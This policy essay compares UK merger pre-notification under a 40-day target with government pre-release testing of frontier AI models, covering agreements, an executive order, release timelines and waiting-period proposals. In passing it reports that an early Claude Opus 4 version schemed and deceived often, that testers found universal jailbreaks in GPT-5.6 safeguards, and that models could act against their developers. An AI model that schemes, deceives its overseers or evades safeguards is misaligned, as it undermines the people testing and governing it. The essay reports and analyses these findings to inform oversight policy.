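The main objection to the 40-day target for informal talks is that it needs a starting point, and a lot of work can happen before then. Freshfields' *CMA consultation on draft revised guidance on the CMA's jurisdiction and procedure* (2025) warned of a new "pre-pre-notification" stage, in which the case team would check the first draft before starting the 40 days. Other respondents to the CMA called this stage "phase zero".

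An invented example shows how this could happen. Under the old practice, a company sends a short first draft on day 0 and answers questions for 70 working days before the formal review begins. Under the new practice, it contacts the CMA on day 0 and spends 30 working days collecting documents and correcting its draft. The case team accepts the draft on day 30, and the formal review begins on day 70. The CMA has met its target, but the company has still waited 70 working days.

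The check on the draft also leaves room for disagreement. Freshfields asked whether a draft would need full information on a narrower market that the CMA or the European Commission had considered in an earlier case without deciding whether it existed. Disputes over the EU's Form CO often depend on the same kind of judgement, but in the UK the dispute could come before pre-notification has officially started.

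In its reply, the CMA (2025) said that a full first draft should make the whole process faster. When companies had sent internal documents in stages, late ones had often raised new concerns, which led to more questions and delayed the formal review. Early contact details mattered because a call with a customer could let the case team drop an issue before asking the companies about it. After the objections, the CMA dropped its proposal to require internal documents for markets where the companies had a combined share of 10% or more. It went back to 15%, and set a threshold of 30% where one company could supply the other.

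The CMA would not set a time limit for checking drafts, however. It said case teams had been pragmatic and were generally able to give feedback readily. Its only firm time limit at this earlier stage is for companies. When the CMA decides to investigate a merger that nobody has notified, and the companies choose to notify it, they normally have to promise a draft within 10 working days.

The objection is less serious if the earlier stage contains only paperwork. The CMA says its officials won't usually hold the teach-in or send information requests until they have accepted the draft. The work done before then should therefore be mostly the companies' own preparation, plus some discussion of what the draft must contain, and officials would not be doing most of the review in secret before the clock starts. Companies would still have to wait, though, and do more work before learning which issues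 the case team cares about.

There is some evidence of delay at this stage, but nobody has published figures for its length. In August 2025 Freshfields said the CMA had so far been transparent and had not asked for unreasonable amounts of information. By April 2026 the CMA had heard complaints that starting pre-notification could be time-consuming and involve repeated, burdensome requests, according to its *Mergers charter* (2026), a blog post on the first year of its new approach. The CMA promised to make its requirements clearer, but it also blamed some of the delay on companies leaving out documents that it then had to chase. O'Carroll reported incomplete first drafts in "several cases".

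Companies would be no better off only if this earlier stage had grown by about as much as pre-notification shrank. If we take the fall from 71 to 39 days at face value, that is 32 working days, or more than six weeks. The average company seems unlikely to have lost that much time without louder complaints. Companies and their lawyers told the CMA they welcomed the quicker talks, though they were speaking to the authority that reviews their mergers.

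In June 2025, the law firm Macfarlanes asked whether the changes would be more than "window dressing". A year later, it thought the CMA was approving mergers suitable for Phase I clearance much faster. The firm relied largely on the CMA's data, which exclude pre-notification, but it also advises companies that go through that stage.

### The filing the CMA rejected

A case team short of time could also push work into the formal review, by accepting an incomplete filing on day 40 and gathering the missing evidence later. The CMA said it would start a formal review only when it had enough information, and would not contrive ways to meet the target. There is little sign in the figures that case teams shifted work this way. The average length of Phase I fell from 36 working days to 29, and the CMA did not suspend its timetable in any case. Four mergers went to Phase II, down from seven the year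 before.

In one case, though, the CMA started the statutory clock and later rejected the filing as incomplete, so the formal review had to start again. The law allows the CMA to reject a filing at any point in Phase I if the companies have left out required information, or if it suspects that they have given false or misleading information or don't intend to go through with the deal. The CMA presented the rejection as a consequence of companies failing to provide information during pre-notification.

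This was probably the purchase of Total System Services, a card-payments company, by Fidelity National Information Services. The CMA cites that merger in its guidance as an example of this power. The companies had a combined share of 70–80% in processing credit card transactions for card issuers, but one contributed less than five percentage points, and they seldom competed for the same contracts. The CMA cleared the deal.

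This kind of rejection weakens the certainty that a time limit is supposed to give companies, because they may have to start again even after formal review has begun. But without the power to reject, companies could hold back documents until the time limit was running and leave officials too little time to read them.

### Did the target cause the fall?

The trial covers one authority over about nine months, with no control group and probably fewer than 20 cases. Several other things changed at the same time.

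The CMA might have sped up without a target, because the government was pressing it to work faster. Compass Lexecon's *UK Mergers* (2026) linked the new approach to the government's call to "rip up the bureaucracy that blocks investment". The trade publication PYMNTS quoted Antonio Bavasso, a competition lawyer at Simpson Thacher, as saying that the government's push for growth had an "immediate and unmistakable influence" on the CMA's merger work in 2025. Macfarlanes noticed shorter talks in the months before the target took effect.

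The cases also changed in 2025/26, when the CMA made 32 Phase I decisions, fewer than in any of the previous 20 years. Only seven cases reached a case review meeting, which the CMA holds internally on mergers that may raise serious concerns, compared with 20 of 41 the year before. By Macfarlanes' count, the CMA had called in nine of the 32 mergers on its own initiative, compared with 26 of the previous year's 41. In two other mergers, it decided to wait to see whether foreign authorities would solve the problem. Companies sent the CMA a record 217 briefing papers, up from 187.

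Easier cases need less time in pre-notification, and a smaller caseload can leave officials more time for each one. But the number of review meetings is an imperfect measure of difficulty, because a more lenient CMA would hold fewer meetings even if the mergers were as hard as before. The figures therefore can't distinguish a change in the mergers from a change in the CMA's attitude to them.

Some of the fall might also have happened by chance. The average of 71 days in 2024/25 equalled the highest of the decade, and it had already dropped from 71 to 65 in 2023/24 without any target.

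Lighter cases or general pressure for speed don't easily explain why the cases under the target finished so close to 40 days. Either would have produced a wider spread, with some mergers taking 20 days and others 60. The target very probably affected when the CMA started its formal reviews, which suggests that officials had considerable freedom over the timing all along and that at least some of the earlier delay was avoidable.

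It is less certain that companies now wait less overall, or that the quicker reviews are as thorough. According to the CMA's annual report, 63% of the people it surveyed were positive about the pace of its casework. The survey was the first of its kind, so there is no earlier figure to compare with, and it covered all the CMA's casework, not only mergers.

A better test would count the days from a merger's announcement to the start of its formal review, as Cook did for the EU. That measure has its own faults, but it includes the time a company spends getting its first draft accepted. If that count fell by about as much as the CMA's figure, the saving would be real. If it barely moved, most of the waiting would have shifted to the period before the clock starts. The CMA has promised to publish the length of pre-notification for individual cases, and announcement dates are usually public. The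 CMA would also have to publish the date it received each first draft to separate the company's preparation from the case team's checking.

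## Government testing of AI models before release: what the record shows

Government bodies in Britain and the United States test some of the most capable AI models before developers release them. Developers take part voluntarily, and the testers have no legal deadline. Developers rarely publish the date a government tester got access, so outsiders can't measure the time from access to release even as roughly as Cook measured pre-notification. The public record consists of a few dates, some published findings, and news reports about two releases in June 2026 that the US government restricted or interrupted.

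### Who tests, and under what agreements

The British government founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and later renamed it the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). It is a research body inside a government department, not a regulator, so it can't demand a model from a developer or forbid a release.

Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal standards agency NIST. In 2024 the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give NIST access to major new models before and after public release. The agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every leading developer, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

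In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, having already renegotiated its earlier agreements, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. In late June, the White House was still pressing Meta to sign one, Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*.

The agreements let CAISI test models before release, assess them afterwards and do other research with the developers. Developers frequently hand over versions with reduced safeguards or none, so that officials can see what a model can do. Staff from other agencies may take part, and some testing can take place in classified settings. In its announcement, NIST did not mention a minimum period of access, a duty to publish results or a power to delay a release, though the agreements themselves may cover these points.

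NIST said CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, which it did not name. The total seems to include assessments made after release, so it isn't a count of pre-release tests.

### The 30-day window in the executive order

President Trump added a second American arrangement on 2 June 2026, when he signed Executive Order 14409. The order, which appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to design a voluntary framework with three steps:

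1. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model", meaning one whose hacking abilities pass a classified threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides.
2. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get early access to the model, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

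Only the second step has a time limit. Trump set no deadline for the NSA to decide whether a model is covered, and no limit on how long a model may stay with trusted partners before everyone else can use it. A model could spend 30 days with the government and then several more weeks with a few selected companies. News reports have often made the process look shorter by describing the window as 30 days before public release.

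The 30 days are also a maximum. When they end, the developer doesn't need approval, and the government doesn't have to reach a conclusion. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing or preclearance of new models. An earlier draft gave the government 90 days, according to TechTarget. It called the final version voluntary "on paper" because companies with federal contracts may feel obliged to take part.

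According to the Congressional Research Service, the voluntary design could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, the government defines covered models too narrowly, or the review is too short to find the risks.

The agencies finished the framework by their 1 August deadline, but the White House would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported that many details of the new process were confidential. The White House had still not released the framework on 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

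By then a coalition of left- and right-wing groups was asking the White House to publish the framework. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) argued that the secrecy favoured large companies, which had read the rules, over open-source developers, whom the government had largely left out of the preview.

Another objection, raised in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), is that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, and that nobody outside government checks the result. The paper recommends using federally funded research centres as independent assessors and having NIST publish the criteria for trusted partners. According to the paper, another assessor would add time and cost, but this would be manageable because the centres already have secure facilities and government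 contracts.

There is a reasonable case for keeping the cyber tests secret, because publishing them could help attackers or let developers train their models specifically to pass them. The case is much weaker for withholding the rules on who counts as a trusted partner or the usual length of each step.

### Access times for five releases

The table covers five releases from late 2024 to mid-2026. "Blank" means the information is missing from the reports, developers' documents and news coverage discussed here. GPT-5.6 has three rows because three groups examined it before its general release.

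| Model | Tester | Access began | Released | Days of access before release | What was published, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | UK and US institutes | Blank | 22 October 2024 | Blank | Joint report, 19 November 2024 |
| OpenAI o1 | UK and US institutes | Blank | 5 December 2024 | Blank | Joint report, 18 December 2024 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Apollo Research, a private group | Blank | 22 May 2025 | Blank | Findings in Anthropic's system card, on release |
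| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | US officials | Blank | 9 June 2026 | Blank | News reports of a finding, 13 June 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 | Four private organisations | 3 June 2026 | Preview 26 June; general release by 9 July 2026 | 23 to preview; up to 36 to general release | Summary in OpenAI's system card, 9 July 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 | UK AISI | Blank | As above | Blank | Summary in the same card |
| GPT-5.6 | US government | Blank | As above | Blank | Blank |

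The table gives only one start date, which is for testing by private testers. It comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). A system card is a developer's description of a model's tests and risks. OpenAI reported that UK AISI tested the safeguards in several rounds but did not say when the first round began.

The card's contents page lists tests by UK AISI and Apollo Research, but none by CAISI. However, OpenAI wrote in its preview announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), that it had shown the US government its plans and the models' capabilities before the launch. Officials may have run their own tests or only seen OpenAI's results.

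A 30-day window of full government access before the preview on 26 June would have opened on 27 May, six days before Trump signed the order. So officials either had less than 30 days or started before the order existed. Neither would have broken any rule, because the framework was still unfinished at the time.

The two institutes published their joint report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet 28 days after the model's release, and their joint report on o1 13 days after its release. The testers' findings on Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.6 appeared in each developer's card at about the time of general release. In all four cases, an independent researcher could not have read the findings and objected before the public got the model.

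### What changed after outside testing

Apollo Research's work on Claude Opus 4 is the clearest case of a tester advising against a release. Apollo advised Anthropic not to release an early version, even for use inside the company, because that version schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic trained the model further before releasing a later version in May 2025, and it published Apollo's advice in the system card. It is hard to say how much difference the advice made, because Anthropic was also finding problems with early versions itself. The card doesn't show whether the advice affected the release date.

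Outside testing of GPT-5.6 led to changes in its safeguards. The four private organisations worked for more than a month, and OpenAI wrote that it had dealt with all their findings before launch. In every round of its own testing, UK AISI found "universal jailbreaks", which are methods of getting past the safeguards for many different forbidden requests. OpenAI worked to block the ones UK AISI reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar weaknesses.

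OpenAI released the model even though the government institute that tested it still had unresolved concerns. The decision wasn't necessarily reckless. OpenAI had given the institute information about the safeguards that a real attacker wouldn't have, which made weaknesses easier to find, and it also relies on other protections, such as monitoring accounts and suspending users.

As far as outsiders can tell, the US government had more influence over the timing of GPT-5.6's release than over the model itself. At the government's request, OpenAI first released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI had not publicly named any of the roughly 20 approved customers, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). The model was broadly available by 9 July, so the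 restricted period lasted 13 days at most.

OpenAI objected that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users, companies and cyber defenders. It agreed to the request because it considered this the best route to a broad release within weeks. OpenAI also justified a phased release on the grounds that its tests could not capture every way people might use the model, so the 13 days may not all be due to the government. The announcement does not link the request to a particular test result.

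The timing helps explain why OpenAI agreed. Two weeks earlier, its rival Anthropic had withdrawn two new models after a government order. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. By Saturday, the Commerce Department had ordered it to block foreign access to them, after officials reportedly found ways around the safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). Anthropic then disabled both models for all customers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*).

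The department agreed to lift the export controls about 18 days later (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*). The controls were the most forceful intervention in the table, but they came after release and did not rely on any testing agreement.

Many cybersecurity experts thought the order was unjustified. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told reporters that almost nobody in the industry saw a factual basis for it. He had reviewed an analysis by Amazon and found no risks in Fable that other publicly available models didn't also have. Amazon is Anthropic's main cloud computing backer, so it was not a neutral source. Outsiders could not easily settle the dispute because the officials' finding reached the public through news reports rather than a published evaluation.

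In late September, OpenAI delayed another new model over security concerns raised by its own researchers, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). A delay alone therefore does not show that outside testing worked, since a developer's own staff may raise the concerns first.

### How far to trust developers' and testers' documents

System cards are fairly good evidence that a test took place and when it began, because the testers would know if the developer made it up. They are also believable when the developer admits something unwelcome. For example, OpenAI had little to gain from reporting that UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round, often within hours.

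They are weaker evidence that the developer solved a problem. OpenAI said it dealt with every finding from the private testers, but that is its judgement of its own work. It also described the safeguards section as a public summary of a longer internal report, and said the summary omits details that could help attackers. That is a sensible reason to omit them, but readers can't check whether those details support the conclusion.

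Testers' reports have a different weakness, because testers depend on developers for access. METR, a private evaluation group, wrote in its 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the report because METR had received sensitive information. METR deserves credit for disclosing this condition, but readers can't know whether the approval process changed the report. Government testers face similar pressure if they need the same companies to cooperate on the next model.

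The record is also biased towards models that reached the public. A developer that abandons a model after a bad test, or fixes it months before launch, may publish nothing about the test. Such cases may exist, since CAISI has evaluated unreleased models. A list of public releases would therefore miss the strongest effects of testing. It would also miss cases where a developer gave testers only a few days and then ignored what they said, unless somebody complained.

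System cards would be more useful if they gave the first and last day of every outside tester's access, because readers could then at least see whether access was getting longer or shorter. OpenAI published the date its private testers first got access, without apparent harm, and publishing the equivalent date for UK AISI seems unlikely to help an attacker.

### How British testers lost access for a time

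In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to British testers before release. It wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared them with partners, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Anthropic had now declined to submit a model to UK AISI twice in a month, according to Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026).

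The White House then dropped the request, according to an 11 October Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Developers could again give UK AISI early access without running into trouble with the administration.

The British government had no legal power to require access. UK AISI had worked with OpenAI through several rounds of testing only months earlier, but that gave it no right to test the next model. The episode also makes testing times harder to interpret, because a short or missing period of access may have nothing to do with the model's risk or the developer's willingness to provide access.

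### Legal duties in December 2026

The main EU and US rules on releasing new models mostly require notices and reports, and none requires a developer to wait for a regulator.

| Rule or commitment | What the developer does | When | Waiting period |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notifies the European Commission of a model that meets the systemic-risk threshold | Within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that the model will meet it | None |
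| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Gives the Commission a safety and security report on the model | By release, or up to 15 working days later in some cases | None |
| California's SB 53 | Publishes a transparency report | Before or at release | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | Nothing yet | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | None |
| US Executive Order 14409 (voluntary) | Gives the government access | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | None |
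| Paris Call (voluntary) | Allows outside testing "where appropriate" | No deadline | None |

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if the developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it. A developer can often predict this before training starts, so the Commission may be notified of a model months before release. But the notification doesn't start a review period, and the developer may release the model without hearing back.

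The code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others signed it, but Meta refused. Signatories must give the Commission a report on each model by the time they release it. If they are acting in good faith and send an interim report first, they can send the full report up to 15 working days later, when people may have been using the model for three weeks. The code also calls for independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator.

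The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 add an informal stage. They encourage developers of models with systemic risk to cooperate closely with the Commission's AI Office while still training a model, so that they can comply more easily and release on time. As in pre-notification, no legal deadline applies to this contact, and it is largely hidden from the public. But the developer doesn't need approval at the end, so officials have less leverage to prolong it.

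The Commission's enforcement powers apply mainly after release. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce these parts of the Act by demanding information, evaluating a model itself, and requiring a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer that expects to face these powers has a reason to talk to officials early, but it can decide when to end the talks.

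California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a report with each new frontier model. In the report, they must summarise their assessment of catastrophic risks and describe how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. Developers can also publish the report on the day of release, so Californians have no guaranteed time to read it first.

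The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, went further than California's law. It would have forbidden large developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that removed the ban and brought the bill close to California's law. Even the original version had no waiting period, since the developer would have judged the risk itself and could have released the model the same day.

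The federal government has kept to voluntary arrangements. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House's "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which focuses on independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). As the title suggests, the companies' obligation is moral, not legal. Some members of Congress have proposed requiring certain AI systems to be tested before release, and the Congressional Research Service lists federal testing requirements as an option for Congress.

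Export controls are the exception to this voluntary approach. The government used them to make Anthropic withdraw models within days, although no statute required the company to submit those models for testing. Developers have to consider that power when deciding whether to accept a voluntary request. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress look at how the Anthropic case affects companies' willingness to comply.

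### The Paris Call

President Emmanuel Macron of France launched the most recent international commitment, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), on 9 November 2026. The Dutch government published the text on Government.nl the next day as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The signatories declare that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks of advanced AI alone.

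*AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that six countries and ten companies signed the call, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral. They promised outside testing "where appropriate", mechanisms for shutting systems down, and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The call doesn't specify how long testers should have, so a developer could give them access the day before release and still claim to have kept its promise.

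The French safety group CeSIA complained that the call lacks a means of enforcement. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it. OpenAI and Anthropic already worked with government testers, so the promise of outside testing adds little to what they were doing.

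## Whether a mandatory waiting period for AI models would move review into informal talks

Neither the EU nor the United States makes developers wait for a regulator before releasing an AI model, so neither provides direct evidence of how a waiting period would affect informal talks. In merger review, officials and companies responded to a deadline by doing much of the work before the formal review period began, and their reasons suggest five conditions that make this response likely. If an AI rule created the same conditions, it would be reasonable to guess that regulators and developers would respond the same way. The analogy can't predict how long their talks would last, because companies in difficult EU mergers spend months on talks partly out of fear of an in-depth Phase II investigation, and most AI proposals include nothing like it.

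Few writers, if any, have published a comparison of EU merger review and AI testing before release. OpenAI's plan for compulsory testing doesn't mention mergers, and a plan from an American advocacy group uses ideas from bank supervision instead. The conclusions below about how developers and testers would behave are therefore inferences from the merger evidence.

### Proposals for compulsory testing and waiting periods

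A notice-and-hold period would require a developer to notify a regulator of a new model and wait a fixed time before releasing it. Among the large developers' plans, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comes close to this. It proposes a law requiring CAISI, the American government's testing centre, to evaluate the most capable models before their public release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release. The law would set a time limit for the evaluation, though OpenAI doesn't specify its length. If CAISI missed the limit because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release its model without penalty. The requirement would take effect only once CAISI had the expertise and capacity to do the evaluations.

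Anthropic's plan in *Policy on the AI Exponential* would give the government more power, including authority to "block or deter dangerous deployments". According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for mandatory third-party testing for cyber and biological risks, loss of control, and automated research that could make those risks grow faster.

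*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes continuous review of large developers instead of a routine waiting period. Government examiners would supervise these developers as the Federal Reserve supervises the biggest American banks. Senior officials could also halt a dangerous model in an emergency, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

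*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, a post by annawang (2026) on the forum LessWrong, contains the proposal most like the merger standstill. A company would have to file a hash of a new model with an auditor, then wait before using the model for anything other than safety testing, even internally. A hash is a short code that identifies one exact version of the model.

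Two older papers describe systems that would involve officials even earlier. *Certified Safe* (2024) outlines a system of approval before development and before release. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that companies notify the government of planned training runs, with a risk assessment and perhaps approval required later on. This would make some early contact a formal duty.

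| Proposal | What starts the wait | Length | When time runs out | Early contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 (in force, voluntary) | Developer gives the government access | Up to 30 days | Developer can go ahead | Talks about whether the model is covered, with no time limit |
| OpenAI | Not specified | Fixed by law, length left open | Developer can release | Private testers can have access before or during the government's review |
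| ARI | Emergency order | 72 hours, or longer if the government goes to court | Order lapses | Continuous examination |
| annawang | Developer files the hash | 10 days at first, perhaps rising to 90 | Developer can use the model internally | Developer tests versions throughout training |
| *Domestic frontier AI regulation* | Notice of a planned training run | Not specified | Not specified | Compulsory notice before training |

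People disagree about the length even when the scheme is voluntary. Some people in the industry pushed for 14 days before Trump settled on 30, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR.

Several pending plans would not require a wait. Under the draft Great American AI Act, developers could publish a transparency report when they release a model, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, includes a testing requirement, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026). In Britain, business secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected compulsory independent testing in December 2026. He warned that Britain could lose access to technology developed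 overseas if it legislated alone, as Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reported.

### Do the five conditions hold?

| Condition | Voluntary American testing now | A statutory hold |
|---|---|---|
| Binding deadline | No | Yes, unless the regulator can easily extend it |
| Ban on proceeding | Not in law, but sometimes in practice | On release, but usually not on internal use |
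| Reviewer's discretion over the start | No legal clock to start | Depends on the wording |
| Repeated dealings | Yes | Yes |
| Confidentiality | Yes | Probably |

Government testing of AI models currently has no deadline, so a statutory waiting period could only bring some of that work under one. The danger is that it would cover much less of the work than its supporters expected.

How much reason a regulator had to start work early would depend on what it stood to lose by missing the deadline. The European Commission has to write a decision that can survive a court challenge. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would only have to make recommendations, and could submit whatever it had on the last day. A regulator that could block a model would need stronger evidence. ARI's proposal, for example, would require substantial evidence of severe harm before a court upheld an emergency order. A regulator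 with more power would therefore probably have more reason to start early.

The executive order doesn't ban developers from proceeding with a release, but they may feel as if it does. According to ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), CNBC reported in July 2026 that the administration was dictating which companies could use the newest models, while a White House official denied that it approved releases. ARI wrote in August that the administration was "regularly preventing" releases on unspecified criteria. A legal commentary on Mondaq suggested that the voluntary reviews might be close to compulsory, because companies that refused would risk scrutiny and reputational damage.

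If these accounts are right, American developers already have something like a standstill obligation with no statutory deadline. They would be worse off in this respect than merging companies, which can at least file and force a decision. A law that clearly stated when the wait ended could leave them better off.

The government's unpublished framework applies to closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities and national security risks but defines neither term clearly, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. If Congress wrote that approach into law, a regulator could refuse to start the waiting period because a model was not final enough, much as a case team can find a Form CO incomplete.

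Filing a hash would leave less to an official's judgement, since the developer either has filed it or hasn't. But in annawang's scheme, the wait applies only to models substantially more capable than the last model to complete it, so informal talks might be about whether a model is covered. Similarly, in simple EU mergers, many of the longer talks are about whether the Commission has authority over the deal.

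Repeated dealings with the same officials, a condition that favours informal talks, would be more common in AI testing than in merger control. Many merging companies deal with the Commission once in a decade, while a few AI developers bring new models to the same testers several times a year. A developer that insisted on its legal rights over one model would soon need those testers' goodwill for the next.

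The executive order provides for nondisclosure terms, and the companies at the White House meeting in August 2026 agreed to a framework that the public can't read, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). OpenAI's plan would require developers to publish the evaluation findings and their response, but it wouldn't require them to publish anything about contacts before the evaluation.

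### Internal use while the talks continue

Merging companies can't combine their businesses while they wait, but an AI developer can use an unreleased model to write code, run experiments and help build its successor. The developer loses sales during a delay but still gets some of the model's benefits, so it has less reason than a merging company to push for the formal review to start. Long informal talks could therefore become easier for both sides to accept.

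The same difference makes a release hold less protective. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) warns that before release, staff could misuse a powerful model, thieves could steal it, or it could act against its developer's wishes. A hold on release alone does not address these risks while the developer and officials talk. METR recommended more testing and forecasting earlier in development.

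AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* goes further, arguing that delaying public release may do harm unless internal use slows too, because the gap otherwise grows between what a company can do and what everyone else can see and prepare for. According to the post, Anthropic had used the first version of its Mythos model internally since 24 February 2026 and had not released it to the public four months later, although selected partners had access. The post accepts that a delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, and its recommendation is tentative.

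A ban on internal use would give the developer much more to lose by waiting and restore its reason to hurry. ARI would apply its safety rules to internal use, and annawang's hold targets internal use directly. The American framework may already restrict internal use slightly. Axios reported that employees' access to a model would be limited during the 30-day review, but did not specify whether this meant the developer's staff or the government's. The report does not suggest that the limit would apply during earlier talks.

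### The case that informal talks would absorb the review

Testers would often be short of time. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* (miclchen) reports that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. The AEF-1 evaluation standard has a similar figure for substantially new systems. A 30-day hold contains only 20 to 22 working days, so it would just cover the minimum if everything worked from the start. The 14-day hold that some in the industry wanted would contain 10 working days.

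Testers can need that much time for one model. METR had access to OpenAI's GPT-5 for four weeks before its release in August 2025 and actively tested it for three. A government office might have several models to test at once, and OpenAI's plan already allows for the possibility that CAISI won't finish. An official who expected to run out of time would naturally ask to see the model, or at least the developer's own test results, before the waiting period began.

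The developer would have good reasons to agree. It would rather learn of a serious weakness while its engineers could still fix it quietly than in a published evaluation a week before launch. It would also remember Anthropic's two withdrawn models. The government at first let one of them return only to a small group of partners, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026). Another month of informal testing might seem worth the delay if it made a similar outcome less likely.

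If officials could also decide when a submission was complete, they would rarely need to miss a deadline. They could ask for another version of the model or another test of its safeguards before starting the 30-day period, and the public record would still show reviews finishing in 30 days.

### The case that they would not

AI developers can't wait as long as merging companies do. Less than three months after the general release of GPT-5.6, OpenAI was already preparing another new model. European industry accepts that complex mergers sometimes need three or four months of talks, but a model may not stay its developer's best product for that long. Developers would also lose customers to rivals during the talks, including foreign rivals and developers of open models, which the American framework leaves out.

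AI developers routinely race to release models and win customers. The closest parallel in merger control is the rare case in which competing deals race to file first for a better legal position. Delay is also expensive in difficult mergers, but the companies' impatience didn't prevent long waits. Impatience would shorten the wait for an AI developer only if the developer had a way to start the review clock.

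Models also change during testing. A proposed merger usually changes little over several months, so early work on it remains useful. But a developer may retrain a model or change its safeguards several times in a month, so tests of an early version may reveal little about the final one. Apollo Research's early testing of Claude Opus 4 was valuable, but the version Anthropic released still needed to be examined.

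Some work done before the model is final would remain useful despite these changes, including designing tests, setting up secure access and learning how the safeguards work. Much of the preparation and some of the testing would therefore probably move into informal talks, but less of the final assessment would do so than in a complex merger. The rule for when the waiting period starts could considerably change how much of this work moves.

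### A 30-day hold and a 60-day review

The assumptions in this example are all invented:

- The hold lasts 30 calendar days.
- The tester needs 60 calendar days with the model.
- The developer has the model ready for release on day 0 and gives the tester access the same day.
- The model doesn't change, and the tester works equally fast before and during the hold.

| Rule for starting the clock | Hold | Testing before the hold | Release | Testing left undone |
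|---|---|---|---|---|
| First access | Day 0 to 30 | None | Day 30 | 30 days |
| Complete file, as judged by the regulator | Day 30 to 60 | 30 days | Day 60 | None |
| Developer's choice: files at once | Day 0 to 30 | None | Day 30 | 30 days |
| Developer's choice: waits | Day 30 to 60 | 30 days | Day 60 | None |

Under the complete-file rule, half the testing takes place before the 30-day hold starts. If the tester needed 90 days instead of 60, the regulator could wait until day 60 to accept the file, and the hold would still last 30 days. Only someone who knew the date of first access would see that the review had become longer.

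If the developer decides when the clock starts, the result depends on what the regulator can do after an unfinished review. Under OpenAI's plan, the regulator couldn't block the release, so the developer would gain 30 days by filing at once. If the regulator could instead impose a further 60-day delay, and did so with probability q when testing was unfinished, filing at once would lead to release on day 30 + 60q on average. Waiting would lead to release on day 60, assuming a finished review brought no further delay, so the developer would do better to wait if q were above 50%. A credible threat to block release can therefore lead to informal talks even when the developer controls the clock.

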